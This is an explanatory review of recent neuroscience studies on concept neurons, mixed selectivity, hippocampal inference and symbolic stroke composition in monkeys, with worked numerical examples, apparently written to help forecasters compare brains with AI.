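A person who meets the same friend at a wedding and at a funeral can remember the two occasions separately. The brain could keep them apart by using cells that fire for the friend at the wedding but not at the funeral. Neurons in the rodent hippocampus often combine information in this way, but there is little evidence that human neurons do. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, taught nine patients short stories, in pairs that shared a person or place. In one story, the narrator ran into Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas. Of 737 units, 33 responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other, and only one of these 33 also responded differently to the two stories about the same person or place. A decoder using all the units in a session identified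 the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, with chance at 50% for both.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found where some of the missing information might be. Each trial started with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?" The patient then saw two pictures from a set of four and chose the one that best answered the question. Among 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, 597 fired differently depending on the picture and 200 depending on the question. One neuron fired for a biscuit whatever the question, while another fired for every picture if the question had been "Older?" Only 50 responded to particular combinations, such as a train when the question was about brightness. The researchers had chosen pictures known to produce responses, so picture neurons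 are less common in general than in this sample.

When the researchers pooled neurons from all the patients, a decoder trained to identify the question during some pictures could also identify it during others, with 76% accuracy against 20% for guessing. Picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex also tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question neurons in the hippocampus. This pattern was absent before the experiment and remained after it, as expected if the synapses between the neurons had strengthened. But this evidence comes from only 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, and only two of the patients showed the pattern clearly on their own.

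Bausch and colleagues describe the two populations as largely separate, and 524 of the 597 picture neurons showed no overall effect of the question. The other 73 did show an effect, which is almost twice the roughly 38 expected by chance if the two kinds of response were unrelated (597 × 200 / 3,109). Some of the excess may arise because both effects are easier to detect in neurons that fire a lot. Still, the brain does not keep the two sets of cells strictly apart.

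### Mixed selectivity in the mouse

A study of mice found a much less clear-cut pattern. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 13,733 neurons in 43 areas of the cortex, using the brain-wide mouse recordings described earlier. The work was led from Columbia University and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and got water when they succeeded. For each neuron, the researchers estimated how strongly its firing depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, the reward, and movements of the whiskers and tongue.

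The researchers then treated each neuron as a point in a space with eight axes. If neurons came in specialised types, the points would form clumps. For each brain area, the researchers compared how clumped the points were with random points from a single smooth cloud of the same overall shape. Only three areas, one primary sensory area each for vision, hearing and touch, were clearly more clumped than the random points. Elsewhere, the neurons responded to varied combinations and formed no clear types. Stefano Fusi, one of the study's leaders, says in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, that specialised neurons exist but are "the exceptions".

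A neuron whose firing depends on several variables has mixed selectivity, which can make stored information easier to use. As a simplification, suppose that a receiving neuron multiplies each input by the strength of its synapse, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. It has to fire for a red circle or a black square, but not for a red square or a black circle.

If one input neuron signals red and another signals circles, no choice of synapses will work. The red circle activates both inputs and the black square activates neither, while the red square and the black circle activate one each. The totals for the first pair therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for the second pair, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. A third neuron that fires only for red circles solves the problem. With strengths of −1 for red,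 −1 for circle and +2 for the mixed neuron, a threshold of −0.5 separates the two pairs:

| Situation | Red neuron | Circle neuron | Mixed neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Black square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Black circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

There are 16 ways to decide which of the four situations should make the receiving neuron fire. The first two inputs allow 14 of them, and the third makes all 16 possible because it responds to the combination of red and circle in a way that no weighted sum of the other two inputs could reproduce. Activity patterns that vary in more independent directions have higher dimensionality, and they allow a simple readout to make more distinctions. Posani and colleagues found that a measure of how many distinctions such a readout could make was above 90% of its maximum in every area they tested.

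Monkeys provide some evidence that this matters for behaviour. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes earlier work from Fusi's laboratory in which dimensionality fell when monkeys made mistakes on a memory task. But high dimensionality also makes it harder to generalise. What the brain learns through a cell that fires only for red circles does not carry over to red squares, as it would with a cell that fires for anything red. The separate content and context cells in people may similarly make it easier to apply a familiar question to a new object.

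### Species, brain region or task

The human and mouse studies differ in too many ways to compare directly. The Columbia analysis covered the cortex but not the hippocampus or amygdala, where many of the concept neurons were found. Brain region can't fully explain the different results, though, because rodent neurons combine content with context in the hippocampus too. That finding in rodents is the best evidence for a real difference between species.

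But "context" for a rodent is often the chamber it is in, while for the Bonn patients it was a question on a laptop. Nobody knows whether the human cells would behave the same way if the patient moved to another room. Each mouse neuron also had more ways to look mixed, because the analysis included the animal's movements, whereas the patients sat looking at pictures. Concept neurons do become less selective when the task requires it. In Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, a neuron that responded to a tie also fired during a picture of a strawberry, but only when the patient had to compare the two.

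Studies of mice don't all agree either. In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues describe distinct types of unit in the taste area of mice that made decisions about what they tasted, whereas Posani and colleagues found no clear types in that area during the wheel task. Differences in task and analysis could therefore explain much of the contrast between mice and humans. Fusi's group is working with Ueli Rutishauser's at Caltech to find out whether human neurons are generalists too, which should help show whether the contrast comes from the methods or the species.

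### Where the facts are

Even a complete list of concept neurons would not show where a person's knowledge is stored. The Shrek cell fires when a patient thinks of Shrek, but no one can tell from its firing that he is green or lives in a swamp. Niediek and colleagues came close to watching people store new facts of this kind. Their patients learned a story that linked up to a dozen pictures in a fixed order, and by the end of the evening they recalled nearly 99% of the items correctly. During recall, concept neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala fired before the picture reappeared. They also fired together during deep sleep, but not in the order of the story. These neurons had responded to the same pictures and names before the patients learned the story, so their selectivity could not have stored the story.

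The story might be stored in the connections between concept neurons, which these recordings can't show. Or the cells might work like entries in an index, with the facts stored elsewhere in the cortex. Brain scans offer some support for the index idea, since thinking about an object involves cortical areas that deal with how it looks or how people handle it. To test either idea, researchers would have to interfere with the cells and see what the patient could no longer remember. The University of Bonn (2026) describes one such experiment, disrupting the interaction between content and context neurons, as an important next step. Until someone does this, a forecaster can't treat the growing number of recorded concept neurons as progress toward understanding how the brain represents knowledge.

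## Inference in the hippocampus

To draw a conclusion, a brain has to represent how things are related as well as what they are. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, trace the best-known theory of how it does this to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In the 1940s, Tolman found that rats familiar with a maze could take shortcuts to a reward and find new routes when he blocked the old ones. He suggested that the rats had a cognitive map, an internal model of how places are related, which let them predict where an untried path would lead.

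Two kinds of neuron later gave this idea a physical basis. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is at a particular spot. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The firing of a single grid cell doesn't indicate which of its spots the animal is at, but the combined firing of cells with different spacings can. On a straight track, for example, if some cells have patterns that repeat every three steps and others have patterns that repeat every four, their combined firing is different at each of twelve consecutive steps.

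Place cells and grid cells behave differently when an animal enters a new room. Place cells switch to firing at new spots, apparently at random, which neuroscientists call remapping. But if two grid cells with the same spacing fired at neighboring spots in the old room, they also do so in the new one. Grid cells therefore seem to represent how movements add up, which is the same in every room. For example, taking one step each north, east, south and west always brings an animal back to where it started.

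People need the hippocampus for memory as well as navigation. *Scenes, Spaces, and Memory Traces* describes patient H.M., who became profoundly amnesic after surgeons removed tissue from his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, to control his epilepsy. Since the hippocampus deals with both places and past events, it may do the same job for both. Family relationships combine according to rules, as movements through space do. For example, a mother's brother is an uncle in every family. On this theory, a rat infers a shortcut using the same machinery that a person uses to infer that two strangers are cousins.

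### An algorithm for unseen relations

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) turned the theory into a computer program. The program's name also honours Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus links memories. The program has to predict each item in a stream of items and the relations between them, such as a name, then "sibling", then another name, without ever receiving the family tree itself.

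The program keeps a code *g* for its current position in the structure and a code *x* for the item at that position. It combines them in a third code, *p*, whose units are active only when a particular position and a particular item occur together. A fast memory, *M*, stores each combination by strengthening the connections between units that are active at the same time, as Hebb proposed for neurons. When a relation *a* arrives, the program first updates its position. In simplified form,

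*g*(new) = *f*(*W*ₐ × *g*(old)),

where *W*ₐ is a set of connection strengths specific to that relation and *f* is a fixed function. The program then uses the new position to retrieve the combination stored there, and reads the predicted item from it.

Suppose the program has practised on many families and now encounters a new one:

| Relation received | Position | Name | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
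| None (start) | 1 | Nora | The program stores Nora at position 1 |
| Sibling | 2 | Tom | It stores Tom at position 2 |
| Sibling | 1 | Nora | It predicts Nora correctly |
| First child | 3 | Lily | It stores Lily at position 3 |
| Aunt or uncle | 2 | Withheld | It predicts Tom |

The numbers are shorthand, since each position is a pattern across many units. The program can infer that Tom is Lily's uncle without being given that fact, because training on earlier families adjusted the connections for "aunt or uncle" until they moved the position code exactly as "parent" followed by "sibling" would. The order matters because "sibling" followed by "parent" would lead from Lily back to Nora.

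Anyone who knows a structure in this way needs to visit each position only once. On one example map, 18 steps are enough to work out all 42 links. The program can also handle comparisons like the one between Ann and Cat. After practising on ordered lists of four to six items, it correctly named B as the item three above E in a new list running from A down to E. It works out such answers from positions on a line, without chaining the statements together.

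After training on two-dimensional maps, many of the position units fired in grids, although Whittington and colleagues had not designed any units to imitate particular neurons. When the simulated animal spent more time near walls or tended to approach objects, some units came to resemble border cells, which fire along walls, or object-vector cells, which fire at a certain distance and direction from any object. The combination units resembled place cells, and they remapped in new environments. In real mice that had to run four laps for each reward, some hippocampal neurons fired mainly on one of the laps, and the program developed similar units.

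The program also led to a new prediction that remapping is not random. If a place cell combines a position code with an item, its preferred spot should move to a place where the same grid cells are active. Whittington and colleagues tested this with data from rats and mice that had explored two environments. They measured how strongly each grid cell fired at a place cell's preferred spot, and correlated the results between environments. The correlations were 0.32 in rats and 0.27 in mice, close to the program's 0.31. These are modest, but random remapping should have produced no correlation.

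Even so, a program can produce the right cells by a method the brain doesn't use. This one learns its relations by backpropagation, a standard AI technique that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce that error. Neuroscientists disagree about whether brains can do anything similar. The program also receives a clear label for every relation and trains on worlds that all share one structure, so it never has to work out what sort of problem it faces. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that the model is not biophysically realistic.

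The combination units offer a solution to the binding problem, because Tom as an uncle and Tom as a son would activate different units. But the model fits people worst on this point, because very few human neurons responded to particular combinations in the tasks that Bausch and colleagues and Rey and colleagues used. The human hippocampus may bind items to positions in some other way, or those tasks may not have required this binding.

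The program is useful to forecasters because it specifies a candidate for the brain's method precisely enough to run. However, its largest families had 31 members, and nobody knows how much of human reasoning has this form. Running it on bigger families would not measure progress toward the brain's method.

### From a sound to a reward

Barron, Reeve and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, gave people and mice versions of the same task. The subjects first learned that certain sounds came just before certain visual cues. Then, without the sounds, they learned that some of the visual cues led to a reward and others to something neutral. Mice got drops of sugar water or plain water, while people got virtual silver coins, which they could exchange for money, or worthless woodchips. Finally, the subjects heard the sounds alone. No sound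 had ever come with a reward, but both people and mice sought the reward more after the sounds that had come before the rewarded visual cues than after the other sounds.

Barron and colleagues also gave some of the mice a protein that stopped neurons in the hippocampal area CA1 from firing under yellow light. When they turned the light on during the sounds, these mice no longer favoured the sounds that implied a reward. The light had no such effect in mice without the protein. Silencing CA1 during the visual cues made no difference, so the mice needed CA1 to get from sound to reward but not from visual cue to reward.

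When a mouse responded correctly to a sound, recordings showed CA1 activity resembling the activity that the matching visual cue had produced earlier, although the cue was absent. Cells that responded to the sound tended to fire first, and cells for the visual cue followed within a fraction of a second. Brain scans of the human hippocampus showed a similar resemblance, and in both species it was absent when the subject made the wrong choice. Barron and colleagues call this a prospective code, because the activity represents what the subject has learned to expect next. The hippocampus did not represent the inferred reward at this point in either species, but in people, activity matching the inferred outcome appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex and the midbrain.

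This makes the silencing result harder to interpret. If the hippocampus supplies the link from sound to visual cue and other areas supply the link from cue to reward, silencing the hippocampus may have removed a memory that the inference needed, without affecting whatever combines the two links. The test with visual cues can't rule this out, because it checked only memory for the link from cue to reward.

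A different pattern appeared while the mice rested. The resting hippocampus produces sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts in which many cells fire together. During these bursts, place cells often fire in the same order as when the animal ran past their spots, but much faster. Neuroscientists call this replay. In Barron's mice, cells for a sound and cells for the reward it implied fired together in ripples increasingly often over the days of recording, even when none of the recorded cells for the visual cue fired. There was no such increase for sounds that implied plain water. The reward cells also tended to fire before the sound cells, the reverse of the order in which the mouse would infer the reward from the sound.

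The resting hippocampus may therefore build a shortcut between events that the animal never experienced together. But Barron and colleagues did not disrupt the ripples, so they could not tell whether the mice relied on the shortcut when they chose.

*Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (Singh and Schapiro, 2026) describes several ways a brain might make such inferences. It could store two episodes separately and link them only when a question comes up. It could also recall the old episode while storing the new one, and link them then. Or it could gradually build overlapping representations of things that have something in common. The gradual process needs the two kinds of episode to alternate during learning, since a long run of one kind would interfere with what the brain had learned from the other. Some behavioural experiments have found signs of linked representations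 only after alternating practice, as this account predicts.

Singh and Schapiro think the hippocampus probably uses all of these strategies under different conditions. The mice may have used more than one, since their hippocampus retrieved a missing link during the test and connected the two ends directly during rest. So the brain may not have a single method that a machine could share, even for a two-step inference.

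### A hidden rule and the geometry of activity

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis, Minxha and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings of neurons in 17 people as they worked out a hidden rule. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. They saw four pictures, including a car and a piece of fruit, and learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct button changed for all four pictures without warning. A patient who had grasped the rule could get the other three pictures right after one mistake, rather than having to discover each change separately.

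Courellis (2025) reports in his doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, that the team recorded 3,124 neurons and analysed 2,694, including 494 in the hippocampus. They divided the sessions by whether the patient did better than chance on the first new picture after the mistake. Patients did well on the other trials in both groups, so even those who did not infer had learned the answers.

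The main finding concerns representational geometry, the way activity patterns are arranged as points. Here is an invented example with two neurons, two pictures and two versions of the rule, where the firing rates are in spikes per second:

| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, rule 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Car, rule 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Fruit, rule 1 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
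| Fruit, rule 2 | 8 | 6 | +2 |

On a graph, these four points form a rectangle. The sign of the difference between the two neurons' firing rates separates the two rules, although no single cut-off on either neuron's rate does. If a decoder learns from the car alone that a negative difference means rule 1, it will also identify the rule correctly for the fruit, because a change of rule moves both points in the same direction. The sum of the two rates identifies the picture under either rule.

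If the two rows of numbers for the fruit were swapped, a decoder trained on the fruit could still identify the rule for the fruit, so the information would still be there. But a decoder trained on the car would get the fruit wrong every time. Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a decoder in conditions that were absent from its training. Courellis and colleagues call the representation of a variable abstract if a simple decoder for that variable generalizes in this way. An abstract representation would let a neuron that receives these signals apply what it had learned about one picture to another. The Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* compares this to a traveller who knows London's traffic and looks the correct way when crossing a road in rural Wales.

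In the hippocampus, the rule became abstract in this sense only in the sessions where patients inferred. The clearest evidence comes from analyzing the pictures two at a time. The researchers could then identify the rule about equally well whether patients inferred (67%) or not (63%), where guessing would give 50%. But a decoder trained on one picture worked reliably on the other only in the sessions with inference. The sessions therefore differed mainly in how the hippocampus arranged the information, since the amount was similar. In the sessions with inference, individual neurons also responded more consistently when the rule changed. A neuron that was selective for certain pictures was more likely to raise its firing for all four pictures, or to lower it for all four.

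On trials where patients who could infer made a mistake, the researchers could not identify the rule from activity in the hippocampus in the second before the picture appeared. After the first session, the experimenters told every patient that the correct answers usually changed together. Five patients who had not inferred in the first session did so in the next, and an abstract representation of the rule appeared in their hippocampus. Four others still did not infer, and their hippocampus showed no such change.

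The pattern of activity is closely linked to the act of reasoning, but the link is a correlation. Stefano Fusi, one of the study's leaders, told the Zuckerman Institute that the structures "were correlated with the ability to reason inferentially". The patients who inferred may have been more attentive or less tired, and nobody altered the geometry to see whether the inferences stopped. The researchers pooled neurons from different patients as if they belonged to one brain, so the geometry is that of a composite. The subgroups were also small. In the three patients who inferred from the start, cross-condition generalization was not reliably better than chance, although a measure based on average activity showed the expected structure.

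An abstract in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) also reports this geometry in three brain areas of monkeys that performed a similar task, and in a simulated neural network trained by backpropagation. Finding the same geometry in a machine would therefore be weak evidence that the machine reasons the way the brain does.

### Overlapping maps and a generative model

Reasoning often requires applying one piece of knowledge to several individuals without confusing them. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) examines how the brain might do this. The researchers recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen; five also had to escape a predator. About 29% of the neurons tracked the patient's own position, and 26% tracked the position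 of the prey that the patient eventually caught. Many neurons tracked both, so the hippocampus did not use separate sets of cells for the patient and the prey.

The two maps used the neurons differently. Ten dimensions of activity captured 71% of the variation in the map of the patient's own position, but only 12% of the variation in the map of the prey. Still, a linear transformation could partly predict one map from the other, and decoders trained to find the position of one also worked for the other. This may help with binding, because "I am in the corner" and "the prey is in the corner" would produce different patterns with the same layout of space. The shared layout also makes it possible to draw conclusions about one character's position from another's, but the experiment did not test whether the brain does this, because the game called for pursuit and did not require such inferences.

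Nalluru and colleagues propose that the hippocampus is a generative model, which means that it represents the hidden causes of what an animal senses and can produce new examples from them. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hidden cause *Z* given the observations *X* is

*P*(*Z*|*X*) = *P*(*X*|*Z*) × *P*(*Z*) / *P*(*X*).

In the button task, the hidden cause is the current rule. Imagine a patient who knows the old answers and expects the rule to change on 5% of trials, and who presses a button she didn't intend on 1%. When she makes an error, the probability that the rule has changed is

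(0.99 × 0.05) / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

She should therefore change her answers after a single mistake, as the patients who inferred did.

Some hippocampal neurons seem to represent things that an animal can't sense directly. Splitter cells, for example, fire at one spot in a maze, at a rate that depends on whether the rat is about to turn left or right. Nalluru and colleagues also interpret replay as training data that the brain makes for itself. They compare it to the Helmholtz machine, an early neural network that alternates between a "wake" phase, in which it infers causes from real data, and a "sleep" phase, in which it picks a cause, generates data from it, and uses the known cause to improve its inferences. The sound and reward cells that fired together in resting mice could be an example of such self-generated data.

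The proposal brings together many findings, but most were already known and also fit the older idea of a cognitive map. Its more distinctive claim is that the hippocampus exchanges predictions with the rest of the cortex and helps train it, but Nalluru and colleagues acknowledge that this exchange is hard to observe. Engineers already build AI systems that infer hidden causes and generate new examples. If the brain does this too, its method may have something in common with theirs, but the proposal is too general to show how much those systems lack.

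### Reasoning without a hippocampus

Patients with brain damage provide some of the missing causal evidence in people. Singh and Schapiro report that, in both rodents and people, damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas typically leaves memory for the original pairs intact but impairs inferences from them. This is evidence that subjects don't fail at inference merely because they have forgotten the pairs.

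Yet many of these patients reason well in other ways. The seven people with hippocampal damage in *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* had an average IQ of 105 and no problems except with memory. In *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories*, 16 patients scored similarly to healthy people on intelligence and executive function, which includes planning and self-control. A patient known as K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus, along with other tissue, in a motorcycle accident. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, he kept his general intellectual ability. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* reports that grammar, reading and number skills develop normally even after hippocampal damage soon after birth.

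One explanation is that the hippocampus matters most when a person has to assemble a structure from separate experiences. In an intelligence test, the information is usually on the page. *Hemispheric Differences in Relational Reasoning* argues that reasoning from statements a person has just seen is very different from inference from pairs learned over many trials, although researchers call both transitive inference. In *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference*, people put relations together in working memory, and scans showed the resulting structure in the parietal cortex but no activity related to the inference in the hippocampus. Scans alone can't prove that the hippocampus played no part, but the result fits the patients' preserved abilities.

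Success with learned pairs does not always require reasoning either. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then prefers B to D. It might have placed the items in order along an imagined line. Or B might have gained some value from its association with A, which is always rewarded, while D lost value from its association with E, which never is. Frank, O'Reilly and Curran (2008), in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, argue that simple learning from rewards can explain such choices in animals and in some experiments with people. They gave volunteers midazolam, a sedative they believe disrupts the hippocampus. The drug badly impaired recall but improved performance on pairs like B and D when people were unaware of the order.

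In *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus*, Greene (2007) criticised the midazolam experiment for assuming that the drug inactivates the hippocampus, and argued that its effects on other brain areas could explain the improvement. Frank and colleagues replied in their 2008 paper. The dispute also shows why a correct answer is poor evidence of how a subject reached it.

If the hippocampus mainly helps people learn relations from experience, someone who reads on one page that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat may hardly need it to compare Ann with Cat, while someone who learns the two facts on different days may depend on it. A machine that used the hippocampus's method would discover how things are related in a brain-like way, but its builders would still have to find out how K.C. reasons without a hippocampus.

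## Monkeys that draw with learned strokes

People who have lost the hippocampus can still understand a sentence they have never heard before, because they know the words and how to put them together. Cognitive scientists call this compositional generalization, the ability to handle a new case by recombining known parts. They have argued for decades about what sort of mechanism it needs.

### The language of thought

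The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in mental symbols, which combine according to rules much as words do. The symbols need not belong to any spoken language. A symbol stays the same wherever it occurs, so the thoughts "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same symbol for a dog.

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this idea to argue against connectionism, the view that thinking arises in networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. They pointed out that anyone who can think that a dog bit a man can also think that a man bit a dog. If both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements, one ability comes with the other. But an engineer could build a network that represents the first thought and not the second, so describing the brain as a network doesn't by itself explain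 why people always have both abilities.

Some connectionists replied that a network can learn the ability from examples, without built-in symbols. Others, notably Paul Smolensky, worked out how a pattern of activity could have parts with distinct roles. Fodor answered that a network like Smolensky's may simply be the machinery that runs a language of thought. If so, the two sides are partly describing different levels of the same system, and one open question is whether brain activity has reusable parts.

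### Adding and multiplying patterns

Smolensky was trying to solve the binding problem, in this case how to keep track of who bit whom. Suppose each word and each role has a pattern of activity across four neurons. Each pattern is a list of four firing rates, measured relative to each neuron's average, so some are negative.

| Word | Word pattern | Role in "dog bites man" | Role pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
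| Dog | (1, 1, −1, −1) | Biter | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Bites | (2, 0, 0, 0) | Action | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Man | (1, −1, 1, −1) | Bitten | (−1, 1, −1, −1) |

The simplest way to combine the words is to add their patterns, which gives (4, 0, 0, −2). But "man bites dog" also gives (4, 0, 0, −2), because the order of addition makes no difference. The total shows which words are present but not who bit whom.

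Now multiply each word by its role, neuron by neuron, before adding:

| Part | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Biter × word | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Action × word | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Bitten × word | (−1, −1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Total | (2, 0, −2, 2) | (2, 0, 2, 2) |

The totals now differ, and one can recover the roles from them. To find the biter in the first sentence, one multiplies its total by the biter pattern again. That pattern contains only 1s and −1s, so the second multiplication cancels the first for the word in that role and leaves the other words scrambled. The result is (2, 0, −2, −2). Comparing this with a word means multiplying the two patterns neuron by neuron and adding up the products. Dog scores 6, bites 4 and man 2, so the dog did the biting. For the second sentence, man scores 6 and dog 2.

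With only four neurons, a longer sentence would soon cause mistakes. Smolensky's own version multiplies every number in the word by every number in the role, which takes more neurons but makes the words easier to tell apart. Neurons could do something like this multiplication. The mixed neuron in the earlier example, which fired only for red circles, multiplied a signal for red by a signal for circles. But that doesn't show that brains bind words to roles this way.

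### Three tests for a symbol

Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, looked for symbols in how two macaque monkeys drew. They reasoned that the neural activity for a symbol should have three properties. It should stay the same when irrelevant details change, which they call invariance. It should have categorical structure, with each symbol having its own distinct pattern and in-between cases falling into one pattern or another. And the same pattern should recur whenever the symbol appears in a new combination.

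Two monkeys practised tracing simple shapes, such as circles, arcs and squiggles, on a touchscreen, using one stroke for each. They earned juice mainly for accuracy, and nobody showed them where to start or which direction to draw. Each monkey settled on its own stroke for each shape, and the two often drew the same shape differently. These differences later helped researchers tell whether a monkey was reusing its own strokes or just following the lines on the screen.

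The researchers first tested the behaviour by moving the shapes up to 9.6 centimetres and making the largest about twice the size of the smallest. These changes were enough to alter how the arm muscles work. The monkeys still used their usual strokes, even where a different one would have meant less movement.

The researchers then showed the monkeys figures that changed gradually from one practised shape into another, for instance from a U to a circle as the gap at the top closed. The monkeys drew figures on one side of a boundary much as they drew a U and figures on the other side much as they drew a circle, rather than changing their strokes gradually. At the boundary, a monkey used the U stroke on some trials and the circle stroke on others, although the figure was identical.

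For the third test, the researchers joined two to six simple shapes into complex figures, which a monkey could divide up in several ways. They counted only the first attempt at a figure as novel. A stroke matched a practised stroke if it was about as close to it as the monkey's ordinary attempts at that stroke, excluding the worst 2.5% of those attempts. In novel figures, more than 74% of each monkey's strokes matched its own repertoire, while fewer than 21% matched the other monkey's. The researchers also made artificial strokes by joining the first half of one practised stroke to the second half of another. Fewer than 43% of the strokes in novel figures matched these, even under a more lenient criterion. So the monkeys were reusing whole strokes, and a shared preference for certain curves cannot explain the result.

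Training had encouraged the monkeys to divide the figures up. On practice figures, but not novel ones, part of the score depended on whether the strokes lined up with the shapes the researchers had used to build the figure. The experiment therefore shows that monkeys can learn to draw by recombining strokes, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would do so unprompted. However, the scoring did not specify how to draw each shape, so it can't explain why the two monkeys' strokes differed.

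### The same properties in the ventral premotor cortex

While the monkeys drew, 512 electrodes recorded from eight regions of the frontal cortex and picked up about 48 units per region. The regions ranged from the primary motor cortex, which helps control the muscles, to prefrontal areas associated with rules and planning. On each trial, the monkey had to hold a finger on a button for roughly one or two seconds after the figure appeared, so the researchers could examine its plan before it moved.

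All three properties were strongest in the ventral premotor cortex, a region towards the side of the brain just in front of the primary motor cortex. During planning, activity there depended on which stroke the monkey was about to make and hardly at all on where the shape was. A decoder trained on shapes in one place could identify the planned stroke for shapes elsewhere. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, activity depended on the shape's location and very little on the stroke.

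When the monkey saw a figure partway between two shapes, activity in the ventral premotor cortex moved towards the pattern for one stroke or the other. For a figure on the boundary, it moved towards the pattern for whichever stroke the monkey then drew. The image was the same on all these boundary trials, so the activity could not simply reflect what the monkey saw. The activity took longer to shift than it did for clear figures, and the monkey took longer to start drawing, as if the two strokes were competing.

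The activity pattern just before a stroke was similar whether the monkey drew that stroke alone or as part of a complex figure. But activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the midline involved in sequences, differed between the two situations.

Schenkman (2026), in *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems*, interviewed two neuroscientists who were not involved in the research. Charlie Wilson said that behavioural evidence for compositional generalization was already plentiful, and that the interesting step was towards a neural basis. He was surprised to see that basis in the ventral premotor cortex alone, since earlier work suggested that the prefrontal cortex handles abstract rules. Tim Buschman praised drawing for allowing a wider range of behaviour than older tasks in which monkeys pushed, pulled and turned a lever.

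A more critical reviewer on PREreview, a site for commentary on preprints, suspected that simplifying the neural activity before measuring it had favoured information about strokes and discarded information about location. The published methods partly support this. For the tests of location and size, the researchers averaged over those variables when they chose which dimensions of activity to keep. The ventral premotor cortex may therefore carry more information about location than the results suggest. But the researchers still found strong effects of location in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex using the same procedure, so the procedure doesn't explain the difference between the regions.

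The reviewer also doubted that the monkeys were recombining anything. A monkey could look at the figure, draw one familiar stroke, look at what was left, and draw another, without representing the figure as a structure made of parts. A code can reuse parts without recording their roles. For example, adding the word patterns in "dog bites man" would pass the third test, because each word keeps its pattern in every sentence, but the sum doesn't show who bit whom. Similarly, a pattern for "circle" that recurs in every drawing doesn't show whether the circle comes first or third. In this task, timing could supply the order, since the strokes happen one after another, but a thought about who bit whom has to keep its parts and their roles together.

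Researchers also did not switch off the ventral premotor cortex to test whether the monkeys would lose their strokes. The region connects directly to the primary motor cortex and the spinal cord, so it is well placed to influence drawing, but the evidence so far comes only from decoding its neural activity.

Rockefeller University's *The neural basis of thought symbols identified for the first time* describes the discovery as being about "the basic units of thought". Winrich Freiwald, who leads the laboratory, compares the region to a "mental typewriter" that specifies which key to press, while another area turns the key into a stroke. The data fit this comparison better than the larger claim. Tian and colleagues themselves write that symbols in animal behaviour may lack important features of human ones. The drawing task did not test three such features. The first is reversible reference,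 which lets a person who learns that the word "dog" stands for a dog also go from the dog to the word. The second is the use of higher-order relations, such as noticing that two pairs of objects are alike because each pair matches. The third is recursion, in which a rule applies to its own result, as when one clause sits inside another.

### Rules for ordering the strokes

A later study from the same group, *Neural Substrates of a Symbolic Action Grammar in Primate Frontal Cortex* (Tian, Garzón and colleagues, 2025), examined how monkeys order strokes. The monkeys learned rules such as "draw all the circles, then all the lines" on figures with no more than two of either shape. They then applied the rules to figures with up to four, so they had not merely memorised particular sequences.

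In a January 2026 preprint (*Neural representation of action grammar structure in primate frontal cortex*), Tian, Hanuska and colleagues used a longer rule: repeat shape A, then B, then C. The number of repeats varied from figure to figure, and nothing on the screen indicated the order. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area reflected the role of the current shape, such as being the one to draw first, regardless of which shape had that role. It also reflected how far the monkey had got through the repeats. The researchers suggest the region may run something like a loop in a computer program, which tracks how many repeats remain and then moves on to the next shape.

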